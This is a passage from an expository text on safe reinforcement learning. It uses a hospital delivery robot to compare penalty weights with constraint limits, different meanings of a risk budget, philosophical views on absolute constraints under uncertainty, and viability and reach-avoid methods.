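The 14 smallest weights left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The multiplier missed only with the five smallest step sizes, including zero, which could not change it. The successful step sizes ranged from about 0.002 to 100, so a designer could choose one with little care.

A finer search might well have found a good weight, as Ramirez and colleagues say in a footnote. Their results went from 54% at a weight of 1 to 75% at the next weight, 2.15, so it would be natural to try something in between. In all 15 successful runs, the multiplier settled between 1.83 and 1.86. The difference in accuracy also reflects the overshoot, since the penalised classifier was at 75% and the constrained one at 70%. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a weight, but not that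 a well-chosen weight would give a worse classifier.

A multiplier adds little computation to each run, about 5% in this experiment and under 2% in the one with digits. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the multiplier can oscillate, and that the policy can break the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly. Researchers are still working on this. For example, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tests a new damping method in simulation. Ramirez and colleagues admit that damping adds its own settings and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data, although a penalty doesn't prevent that either.

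### Penalties and limits for a video-game character

The classifier did not act in an environment, so its results are limited evidence about agents. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) had already compared the two approaches for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. These rules specify how a character should behave and don't protect anyone from harm, but the tuning problem is the same.

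They first gave each requirement a penalty and tried seven weights for it, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, this took seven training runs, and all seven agents met the requirement. Many of them also did the task well. Adding the lava requirement raised the number of combinations to 49, and only two produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and did the task well.

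The number of combinations grows quickly, and lava often lies between the agent and its goal, so the agent crosses the lava if the weight is too low and fails to reach the goal if it is too high. The two successful pairs of weights, 0.1 and 2, and 0.25 and 1, suggest no simple rule for guessing a third. Still, Roy and colleagues trained only one agent per combination, and their grid was coarse, so good weights could lie between its points. The result for a single requirement also favors penalties. The hospital robot has only one cost, so its designer could simply choose a very large penalty.

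Roy and colleagues used "indicator costs" for the constrained version, which are 0 or 1 at each step, like the hospital robot's. The average cost is then the share of steps on which an event happens, so the designer can set a limit such as "in lava on at most 1% of steps" without any trial runs. They report that Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, first had to train an agent without constraints to learn the normal range of costs. A limit chosen from such a run is not much easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

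Indicator costs also make it easy to require the opposite of a behaviour. If a designer turns a penalty for unsafe steps into a bonus for safe ones, the agent can earn more by arriving later. With an indicator cost, the designer swaps the 1s and 0s and still sets an upper limit. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same case for indicator costs and calls this "zero-shot" specification because it needs little or no tuning.

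As with the template of Ishihara and colleagues, however, a limit on the share of steps with a collision can be misleading. If the limit is 0.4%, the robot can lower its share on corridor trips from 0.5% to 0.38% by waiting at the dock for three steps before it sets off. It still hits just as many people, so a limit per trip is safer for collisions.

Roy and colleagues tested five constraints, the three above plus limits on speed and on time spent off the ground. Agents trained with any one of them learned both to comply and to do the task. With all five at once, the agent met every constraint but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on trivial behaviour that satisfied the constraints, and almost any change would have broken one of them. An excessive penalty causes much the same failure, so replacing weights with limits had not removed it.

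Part of the trouble came from a change they had made to stop multipliers from growing out of control. To show why the change was necessary, they had given an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the constraint grew until learning collapsed, and the agent did not recover when they replaced the constraint with a feasible one. They therefore made all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1. This kept learning stable, but while an agent was breaking several constraints, almost no weight remained for the main reward.

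To fix this, they made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to do the task and satisfy the other five constraints. It learned faster when the weight on the main reward could also rise with the multiplier for success, because that reward gave it feedback along the way. In a larger game world with hills and buildings, an agent with four behavioural constraints and a required success rate of 80% also learned to comply and reach its goals, though it needed up to 50 million steps.

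The penalised and constrained agents are hard to compare directly because their training differed. Each of the 343 penalised agents trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Roy and colleagues also added the success requirement only to the constrained agents. Their results show that a designer can get several behaviours at once by stating limits, but we can't tell from them how many of the penalised agents would have succeeded with longer training or a larger reward for arriving.

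### What later experiments add

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, defend penalties by criticising indicator costs. With these costs, a near miss counts as safe, so the agent has to collide many times before it learns where the danger is. Their penalty is instead the fraction of situations close to a known unsafe one in which the policy would choose the dangerous action. The agent can therefore learn about a whole area without visiting every part of it.

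In simulated navigation with a small wheeled robot, Marchesini and colleagues report fewer unsafe steps with their method than with a constrained one, while the robot still earned good returns. Their method also did better than penalties based on ordinary collision costs, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the more informative signal rather than from using a penalty. A designer might get a similar benefit by limiting the same signal, although the researchers argue that constrained methods work poorly with a signal that changes whenever the policy does. Someone also has to specify in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations.

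They add that a penalty may leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a constraint rules policies out. But they concede in a footnote that a penalty does change the best policy in navigation, where a safe robot has to go around obstacles. Any penalty that is needed to make the best policy safe must change which policy is best, which is also why a collision penalty is not reward shaping in the strict sense.

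More recent results support the claim that weights do not carry over between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its return without a penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A designer who reused a weight of 30 from one task could therefore lose a large part of the return in another. However, the researchers ran this test to set an upper bound for an adjustable multiplier, so their constrained method also needed a search over weights.

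## Satisfied on average, with high probability, or always

A designer who states a limit does not have to search for a penalty weight, but still has to decide what it means for the limit to hold. The designer could require the robot to stay within the limit on average, on almost every trip, or at every step. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### Four meanings of one limit

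*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of constraint that researchers commonly use. Most differ in whether they limit an average or a probability, and whether they apply to a whole trip or to each step. To see why this matters, we can compare the corridor with an imaginary route through a loading bay, where 99 trips in 100 have no collisions and the other has five. Let C be the number of collisions on a trip.

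| Meaning | Formula | Corridor | Loading bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average stays within a budget | E[C] ≤ d | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A collision is unlikely | P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ | 5% | 1% |
| The worst trips are not too bad on average | CVaR(C) ≤ k | 1 | 5 |
| There is never a collision | P(C = 0) = 1 | Fails | Fails |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is here the average number of collisions over the worst 1% of trips. A limit on the average number of collisions per trip doesn't distinguish between the two routes. A limit on the probability of a collision favours the loading bay, and a limit on CVaR favours the corridor. The hospital has to decide whether five collisions on one trip are worse than one collision on each of five trips.

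The first three quantities always stand in the same order:

P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] ≤ CVaR(C)

Every trip with a collision adds at least 1 to the total, so the average number of collisions per trip can't be smaller than the share of trips that have one. The average over the worst trips, in turn, can't be smaller than the average over all trips. A limit on any of these three quantities therefore also limits the smaller ones, but not the larger ones. A limit of zero on any of them rules out collisions altogether, so the choice of formula matters only when the hospital tolerates some risk.

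Researchers also use the term "conditional value at risk" for different quantities. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) use it for the average amount by which a trip exceeds its allowance. With an allowance of one collision, that average is 0 for the corridor and 0.04 for the loading bay. A designer who copies a limit from one paper into a method that defines the term differently could therefore get a robot that behaves very differently.

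"Never" is the natural meaning when a single bad moment does the damage. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected total spreads the danger at one moment over the whole trip. A car has to keep a safe distance all the time, and a good average distance is no help if it crashes. They define a function h(s) that is above zero when the state breaks the rule, and require its highest value over the trip to be zero or less:

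max h(sₜ) ≤ 0, over all steps t

Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least half a metre from people, and h is 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person. On a trip with distances of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 metres, the average distance is about 1.5 metres, but the trip fails because the highest value of h is 0.1, which is above zero. A policy can pass this test only if it starts in the viability kernel, because every other state eventually leads to a violation.

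Yu and colleagues, like So and colleagues, assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so their test is hard to apply in a corridor where someone may walk into the robot from behind. Stricter constraints also tend to reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out.

A limit can apply to every trip without being zero. The hospital might accept two light bumps on any trip but never a third. The robot then has to keep count, because a risk that was acceptable at the start of the trip is no longer acceptable after two bumps. Jiang and colleagues add the running total of costs to the state so that the policy can take it into account. A policy that ignores the total may take needless detours early on or exceed the limit later.

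### A 2% budget for pharmacy trips

Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.02 collisions per pharmacy trip. The corridor has 0.05 and the detour has none, so the robot can use the corridor on some trips as long as it takes the detour on the rest. If it chooses at random before it leaves the dock, and q is the probability that it takes the corridor, then:

0.05q ≤ 0.02, so q is at most 0.4
average steps = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16

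The best admissible policy takes the corridor on 40% of trips and saves an average of four steps compared with always taking the detour. (No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best policy.)

The chance of a collision is 5% on trips through the corridor, and the average is 2% only because it includes trips by other routes. Limiting the probability of a collision to 2% per trip would make no difference here, since no trip has more than one collision. To keep the robot out of the corridor, the hospital could apply the 2% limit to each route separately. A limit on the average number of collisions over the worst 2% of trips would keep it out only if that limit were zero. With a limit of 0.5, the robot could still use the corridor on 20% of trips, because 1% of all trips would then have a collision, which is half of the worst 2%.

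Under the same budget, the robot could use the corridor on 40% of laboratory trips, for an average of 70 steps. If the hospital instead sets one combined budget for both destinations, the robot can offset riskier trips to the laboratory with safe trips to the pharmacy.

### Small risks over many steps

A limit on each step can look strict and still allow a great deal of harm. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of a collision at every step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one collision is:

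1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

On a trip of 20 steps, the chance of a collision is only about 2%. To keep it at 2% over 1,000 steps, the designer would have to lower the risk per step to about 0.002%, or one collision in roughly 50,000 steps.

The 63% figure assumes that the risks at different steps are independent. If a faulty sensor instead makes the robot hit people at every step of one run in 1,000, the risk per step is still 0.1%, but so is the chance that a run includes any collision. Designers often don't know how the risks are related, but they can add up the risks of the separate steps, and the sum is never lower than the chance of a collision during the run. Here the sum is 100%, well above 63%. Wachi and colleagues explain that some algorithms limit this sum because the probability of any violation is hard to work with directly. Limiting the sum makes the robot at least as safe as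 the designer asked, but it also leads to some unnecessary detours.

This reasoning fails if the designer discounts the costs. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 390 counts as less than 0.02, so the robot could hit someone at that step on every delivery round and still meet a discounted budget of 0.02. A robot that runs forever with a 0.1% collision risk at every step is certain to hit someone eventually, but its expected discounted cost is only 0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 0.1. Many standard algorithms use discounted costs, so a designer who reads their budgets as probabilities will underestimate the danger on long tasks. A budget of zero avoids the problem, because even a heavily discounted collision has a cost above zero.

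### Nozick and the act that prevents worse

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick drew a distinction that no choice of budget captures. He contrasted a side constraint, which forbids violating people's rights in pursuit of any goal, with the goal of keeping the total number of violations low. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example of a mob whose rampage would violate many people's rights. If violating one innocent person's rights would prevent the rampage, doing so would serve the goal, but the side constraint forbids it. A University of Virginia lecture, *Nozick on Rights* (2019), adds that the constraint applies even when breaking it once would keep the same person from breaking it many times later.

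A limit on total cost can permit a robot to push one person to avoid more collisions later. Suppose a robot in a crowded lobby can either push past one visitor now, which is a certain collision, or wait and then bump into three people on average as the crowd moves. If the limit is one collision, the robot has to push. If a side constraint forbids pushing people, it has to wait.

To express Nozick's idea, the designer has to remove pushing from the actions available at each step, whatever the consequences of not pushing. Even a rule against all collisions is different, because pushing and waiting both break it in the lobby, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. If the designer fixes this by telling the robot to have as few collisions as possible, the robot will push the visitor again.

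The standard objection is that if collisions are bad, it seems irrational to prefer three to one. Nozick replies that a person is not a tool for other people's purposes, and that adding up violations treats the visitor as a tool for protecting the crowd. According to *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* does not develop this reply into a full justification. The 2005 paper tries to supply one, starting from the claim that people may refuse to sacrifice themselves for the best overall outcome. It argues that this permission would be worth little if others could force the sacrifice on them, so there must also be a restriction on others.

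This defence works better for the lobby, where the robot pushes the visitor to get what it needs, than for the corridor, where a collision is an accident that helps nobody. Nozick's argument therefore supports a ban on certain deliberate acts more clearly than a zero budget for accidents. He may not have thought even the ban was absolute, since Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points to a footnote in which Nozick comes close to withdrawing it.

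Designers can partly reproduce Nozick's constraint by including only the robot's own collisions in the cost. The robot then has no reason to hit one person to stop another robot from hitting five. But it can still cause one collision now to avoid several of its own later, which Nozick's constraint would not allow.

### Jackson and Smith on two acceptable risks

The robot in the lobby knows that pushing will cause a collision, but accidents are uncertain. A rule against any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid driving a friend to the airport, while a rule that applies only when death is certain would almost never apply. The obvious compromise is to permit an act only if its chance of breaking the rule is below some threshold t.

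Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds lead to a paradox. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill, but absolutely wrong if the skier is innocent and has no idea of the danger. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold is 5%. Each shot is permissible on its own. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is:

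2 × 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0784

This is above 5%, so the bystander may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both.

In engineering, too, a low risk per step can add up to a high risk per trip. Engineers usually limit the probability of any violation over the whole trip, so the more risk is taken early, the less risk is allowed later. Huemer argues that such a limit is unworkable over long sequences. Suppose the threshold is again 5%, and courts convict only defendants whose chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. Over a million convictions close to that limit, they would still punish about 50 innocent people. Keeping the chance of ever punishing an innocent person below 5% would therefore require shutting down the courts.

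Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds by judging each choice separately. If each shot is permissible, so is the pair, and the combined risk doesn't matter. The same holds if the bystander fires one bullet that hits both skiers, provided that shooting only one was possible. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, the bystander faces a single choice with a 7.84% risk and may not shoot. Tarsney admits this is very hard to accept, but he considers the alternatives worse. If past risks counted, one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, because the first had used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

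This seems much less strange for a robot than for a person. After several risky trips, a hospital could reasonably send its robot by the detour for the rest of the day. Judging each choice separately would be a poor policy for a machine that repeats the same choice thousands of times, because on Tarsney's figures, 1,000 independent risks of 1% make at least one death almost certain (about 99.996%).

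Another reply changes who the threshold protects. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, start from what each individual is entitled to object to. The bystander may shoot both skiers because neither has more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim. In mathematical terms, this replaces one limit on the chance of hitting anyone with a separate limit for each person:

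P(the robot hits person i) ≤ t, for every person i

Huemer replies that the paradox returns when several risks fall on the same person. He also describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which kills a million innocent people. Under a personal threshold of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the person but may let the computer destroy a city, because each resident's risk is only 10%. A hospital can guard against this by combining a limit for each person with a limit on the total.

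Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. This is a fixed penalty, so any violation is allowed if the benefit is large enough. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) stays closer to a constraint. It first rules out acts that do too badly on average by the standard of duty, then chooses the best of the rest. This works like a limit on expected cost and has the same weakness, because an act that might lead to a serious violation can still have an acceptable average if most of its possible outcomes are harmless.

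### Who sets the budget and who bears the risk

None of these formulas determines what number the hospital should use. Yu and colleagues say that a suitable cost limit depends on engineers' intuition and varies between tasks, and philosophers raise the same complaint about moral thresholds. It is unclear, for example, why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Tarsney derives a threshold from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In his simplest case, this rules out a risky act only when the chance of breaking an absolute duty is at least 50%. He treats this as a minimum restriction, since a judge should obviously not convict someone with a 49% chance of being innocent.

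A threshold can also follow from how heavily a harm is weighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100 units in total and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. It is then never right to do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10% is acceptable if the act saves enough lives. Anyone who defends the 10% threshold has to defend those two values, just as a designer who sets a penalty for collisions has to defend its size.

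A hospital would probably find it easier to start from the harm it would accept in a year. With 20 pharmacy trips a day, or 7,300 a year, a budget of 2% per trip means about 146 collisions a year, which managers might well refuse even if they would approve the 2%. If they would accept only one collision a year, the budget has to be about 0.014% per trip, and the robot can use the corridor on only 20 trips a year.

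The people in the corridor bear all of this risk, while the benefit of faster deliveries goes mostly to the wards. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A nurse who walks the corridor every day and also needs the medicines might accept the arrangement, but a visitor benefits less from it. Philosophers who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule disagree about whether to ask before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, each person faces only a small risk, and many people accept small risks for small conveniences. Afterwards, a patient with a broken hip has a much stronger complaint than anyone whose delivery would have taken ten steps longer.

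An average budget also doesn't control how the risk is shared among people. If 40% of pharmacy trips are at night, the robot can meet the 2% budget by using the corridor on every night trip and never during the day, so that the night staff have all the collisions. A limit for each person would prevent this, but the hospital would need to know who is in the corridor and how often.

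## When no safe route to the goal exists

In most of the examples so far, the hospital robot could make its delivery within the budget. Suppose builders now close the detour to the laboratory, leaving only the corridor, where the 5% chance of a collision exceeds a budget of zero. The robot can stay safe or set off for the laboratory, but no policy guarantees that it arrives without a collision. The designer has to decide what the robot should do in such cases, and the robot has to detect them while it can still choose a safe action.

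### Safe now but bound to fail

Rejecting every move that ends in a collision is not enough to keep a robot safe, because a crash may already be unavoidable. Suppose a robot is driving towards a closed fire door. Its speed is the number of metres it covers per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 per step. At speed 3 with 2 metres left, it can brake to speed 2 and end the step just short of the door. The check allows this move because it doesn't end in a collision, but on the next step the robot has to travel at least 1 metre and hits the door.

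*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with the viability kernel, the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. Once the robot leaves the kernel, it eventually fails. The robot therefore has to check that each move keeps it in the kernel, and every state in the kernel has at least one move that does.

One way to find the kernel is to start with all states that are not failures and repeatedly remove those from which every move leads out of the set. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the procedure like this:

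K₀ = all states that are not failures
Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action is certain to lead to a state in Kₖ

For the robot and the fire door, the table gives the free floor, in metres, that a state needs to belong to each set.

| Set | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₀: no collision yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K₁: can avoid one for 1 more step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| K₂: can avoid one for 2 more steps | 0 | 1 | 3 |
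| K₃ | 0 | 1 | 3 |

K₃ equals K₂, so further rounds would remove nothing and K₂ is the kernel. The state where the robot has speed 3 and 2 metres left is in K₁ but not in K₂.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also counts a state as inside the kernel only if the robot can avoid failure from there with probability 1. This is a strict condition when outcomes are uncertain. A robot halfway down the hospital corridor is outside the kernel if someone might walk into it whatever it does, even though most of its trips end well.

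### Staying safe and also arriving

The robot may be unable to do its job even from a state in the kernel. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) study the reach-avoid set, the states from which the robot can reach the goal without failing on the way. They warn against computing it as the overlap between the states that can reach the goal and the states that can stay safe. With the detour closed, the dock is in the overlap because the robot can reach the laboratory from there and can also stay safe there, but no single plan does both.

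The reach-avoid set is usually smaller than the kernel, but it can include states outside the kernel. Suppose the delivery hatch is in the last metre before the fire door. The robot at speed 3 with 2 metres left reaches the hatch and crashes on the next step, which satisfies "safe until goal". A designer who wants the robot to stay safe afterwards can require it to arrive at speed 1 or less, so that it can stop. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, note that, in general, if the robot can remain in the goal set for ever, it can also remain in the reach-avoid set for ever.

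### The reach-avoid value function

A single number per state can tell us whether the state belongs to the reach-avoid set. The designer first defines two functions of the state x:

g(x) ≤ 0 when x is in the goal set, and g(x) > 0 elsewhere
h(x) > 0 when x is unsafe, and h(x) ≤ 0 elsewhere

If the robot ends its trip at step T, the trip's score is the largest of g at that step and all the values of h up to then. The value V(x) is the lowest score the robot can achieve from x by choosing its actions and when to end the trip. It is zero or less exactly when the robot can reach the goal safely. So and colleagues use the following recursion for a given policy, and Hsu and colleagues use it with the best available action:

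V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), V(next)}}

The minimum compares ending the trip here with carrying on. The maximum ensures that nothing the robot achieves later can cancel a violation now.

A robot moves along a row of six cells. The goal is in cell 6, and cell 3 has a wet floor that the robot must avoid. On each step the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays put. The function g is −1 at the goal and the number of cells to the goal elsewhere, and h is 10 on the wet floor and −1 elsewhere. The first guess assumes that the trip ends immediately, so it is the larger of g and h. Each round then applies the recursion to the values from the round before, using the lowest value among the cells the robot can reach in one step.

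| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 (unsafe) | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| h | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First guess | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After one round | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 4 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For cell 5, the first round gives max{−1, min{1, −1}} = −1. The success spreads to cell 4 in the second round. A third round changes nothing, because cell 3 stays at 10 whatever values its neighbours have. The reach-avoid set is therefore cells 4, 5 and 6. Cells 1 and 2 are in the viability kernel, since the robot can wait there forever, but it can't reach the goal safely from either.

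The sign of V shows whether a safe route exists, but its size is harder to interpret. The 4 in cells 1 and 2 is the value of g in cell 2, the closest the robot can safely get to the goal. If the designer had set h to 1 on the wet floor, both cells would have a value of 1, and a robot that minimises V would drive straight across, even though the sign would still be correct. As So and colleagues point out, any policy with a value of zero or less solves the reach-avoid problem, so there is no need to push the value lower. Where the value is positive, the designer has to decide separately what the robot should do.

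The recursion also has more than one solution. If the first guess for cells 1 and 2 were −1, no later round would correct it, because the robot can stay put and each cell would then confirm its own value. Hsu and colleagues fix this with a discount factor, treating 1 − γ as the chance that the trip ends at the current step:

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{g(x), h(x)} + γ max{h(x), min{g(x), V(next)}}

This version has only one solution, and it errs on the side of caution. With γ at 0.9, cells 4 and 5 have values of −0.52 and −0.8, so both still count as successes. With γ at 0.5, their values are 1 and 0, so cell 4 wrongly counts as a failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that the robot can succeed from every state in the discounted set, and that under mild conditions this set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

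### Learning the sets from experience

Exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about five continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. They therefore trained neural networks with the discounted recursion, but the proof that the recursion is cautious doesn't cover a network's approximation errors. They measured how often the network predicted success but the learned policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

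For the single cars, Hsu and colleagues addressed false successes by simulating the learned policy from the current state and trusting only the result. This guarantees a false-success rate of zero if the simulator is accurate. They also trained agents on an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties. In a layout with two thin obstacles, those agents failed to get round the obstacles from the central region, while agents trained with the reach-avoid recursion mostly succeeded. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary values changed too abruptly at the obstacles for the network to learn them, so the failure may be a training problem rather than proof that no penalty would work.

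Neither the kernel nor the reach-avoid set includes a reward to maximise. Yu and colleagues combine the kernel with one in reachability-constrained reinforcement learning. Their safety value, the highest h on a trip, follows a simpler recursion without a goal:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(next)}

From states inside the kernel, the policy should maximise its return while keeping V_h at zero or less. From states outside it, the policy should ignore the return and minimise the worst violation. Since nobody knows the kernel in advance, a network learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The multiplier stays finite where the policy can satisfy the constraint and rises towards a large cap where it can't, so the reward stops mattering there.

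For a simulated point with limited acceleration, the learned set closely matched the kernel from a numerical solver. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended above and below the permitted range of heights. The trained policy followed the circle where it could, without violations. Policies trained with a fixed penalty or a limit on average cost earned more reward but left the permitted range. Another policy, trained with a hand-designed safety function, stayed within the range but only flew horizontally. These results apply to finished policies; early in training, the new method caused more violations because it explored the edge of the kernel.

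*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes with a method called RESPO, which estimates the probability that even the safest policy will eventually violate the constraints. But in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), both RESPO and the method of Yu and colleagues reached the goal less often than the paper's new algorithm and had a high probability of violation. One of the two tests used a grid where moves did not always go as intended, which the method of Yu and colleagues was not designed to handle. The results are therefore stronger evidence against RESPO, although they come from the developers of a competing algorithm.

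Fontanari and colleagues learn the probability of reaching the goal before failing. The value is 1 at the goal, 0 in an unsafe state and the average value of the next state everywhere else. The corridor scores 0.95 under this method, whereas a worst-case method counts it as a failure. They also criticise methods that estimate only the risk of failure, because these can't distinguish states where the robot can reach the goal from states where it stays safe but never reaches the goal. In the row of cells, such a method would rate cell 2 as highly as cell 4.

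Wang and Zhang explain that discounting causes another problem on long tasks because it shrinks the values towards zero, so a small error can flip the sign. They instead train a series of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each of the sets K₁, K₂ and so on. For a simulated car near a round obstacle, the overlap with a numerical solution was 99.3%, compared with 94.5% for FISOR, an earlier method that uses discounted values. However, the classifiers accepted 0.4% of the unsafe states, while FISOR accepted none. All its errors were rejections of safe states, 5.5% of which it rejected, so a hospital might reasonably prefer FISOR despite its lower accuracy.

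In general, designers can't assume that errors will be on the safe side. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) warns that a network trained for many obstacle layouts can err in either direction, so an unsafe state may look safe in a rare layout. Jang and Xiao train their network to start from a small safe set and expand it towards the true one.

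### What the robot can do instead

With the detour closed and a budget of zero, the robot could refuse the errand. It would estimate the value of the laboratory trip before leaving the dock and, if the value is above zero, report that the trip is impossible. Fontanari and colleagues suggest a similar use for their probabilities, which a robot could also monitor during a task. Refusal works only while the robot can still stop safely, so it does not help the robot that is 2 metres from the fire door at speed 3. The estimate must also be accurate, because an overcautious one leads to needless refusals.

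The robot could also go as far as is safe, like the drone that followed only part of its circle. In the row of cells, this means waiting in cell 2. Whether that helps depends on the errand. If the robot is carrying blood samples, a nurse could collect them from the corridor entrance, but if nobody comes, it would have been better to leave them in the refrigerator.

Third, the robot can ask for a different goal. With a goal-conditioned policy, it could evaluate several destinations and suggest those it can reach safely, such as a handover point at the near end of the corridor. A person should choose among them, because a robot that picked its own goal and was rewarded for arriving would earn the most by picking its own dock.

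If the delivery can't wait, the hospital can relax the constraint by raising the budget to 0.05 collisions per trip, which allows the robot to use the corridor. A designer can also build the relaxation into the problem, perhaps without meaning to. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to reach the goal safely with probability at least p. The agent minimises a running cost such as energy when it can meet that requirement, and otherwise maximises its chance of arriving safely. Suppose the hospital sets p at 0.99. The robot has only a 0.95 chance of arriving safely through the corridor, but it has no chance if it waits at the dock, so it takes the corridor.

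Under Yu and colleagues' rule, the same robot stays out of the corridor. The dock is inside the viability kernel, so the robot must avoid every safety violation, however little reward it receives. Both rules put safety before efficiency, but they differ on whether failing to arrive counts as a safety failure. A designer who asks for "safety first" has to decide this before choosing an algorithm.

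The rule of Yu and colleagues is a strict priority ordering, so no amount of reward can justify leaving the kernel. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also maximise return where the robot can stay safe, and focus on limiting violations or recovering where it can't. But the designer still has to define what counts as the smallest violation. Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from people and finds itself 0.3 metres from a visitor. If only the worst moment counts, staying there forever is as good as backing away, because the worst moment has already happened.

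RESPO instead minimises the total violation over time. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a proof that this leads the robot back to safety whenever some sequence of actions can do so. But if the total only counts unsafe steps, the robot would choose one step within 0.1 metres of someone over three steps at 0.4 metres.

### Does a strict constraint reward doing nothing?

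Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can usually stay safe by remaining at rest. Critics can therefore object that a strict constraint produces machines that stay safe by doing nothing useful. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, for example, an earlier method called CPQ kept within the cost limit on all nine simulated driving tasks but had a negative return on each. Roy and colleagues also describe an agent that met five constraints but never reached its goal.

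One reply is that a constraint only rules policies out, and the reward still decides among the rest. While the detour is open, a robot that never leaves its dock loses 200 points by the time limit, and one that takes the detour loses 110. A zero budget gives it no reason to stay. Wang and Zhang's own method also kept within the limit on all nine driving tasks, and its average return was 0.58, compared with −0.06 for CPQ. So the limit did not force CPQ's agents to drive badly. (The new method had a head start, because it copied the best low-cost recordings and used the learned sets to check each action.)

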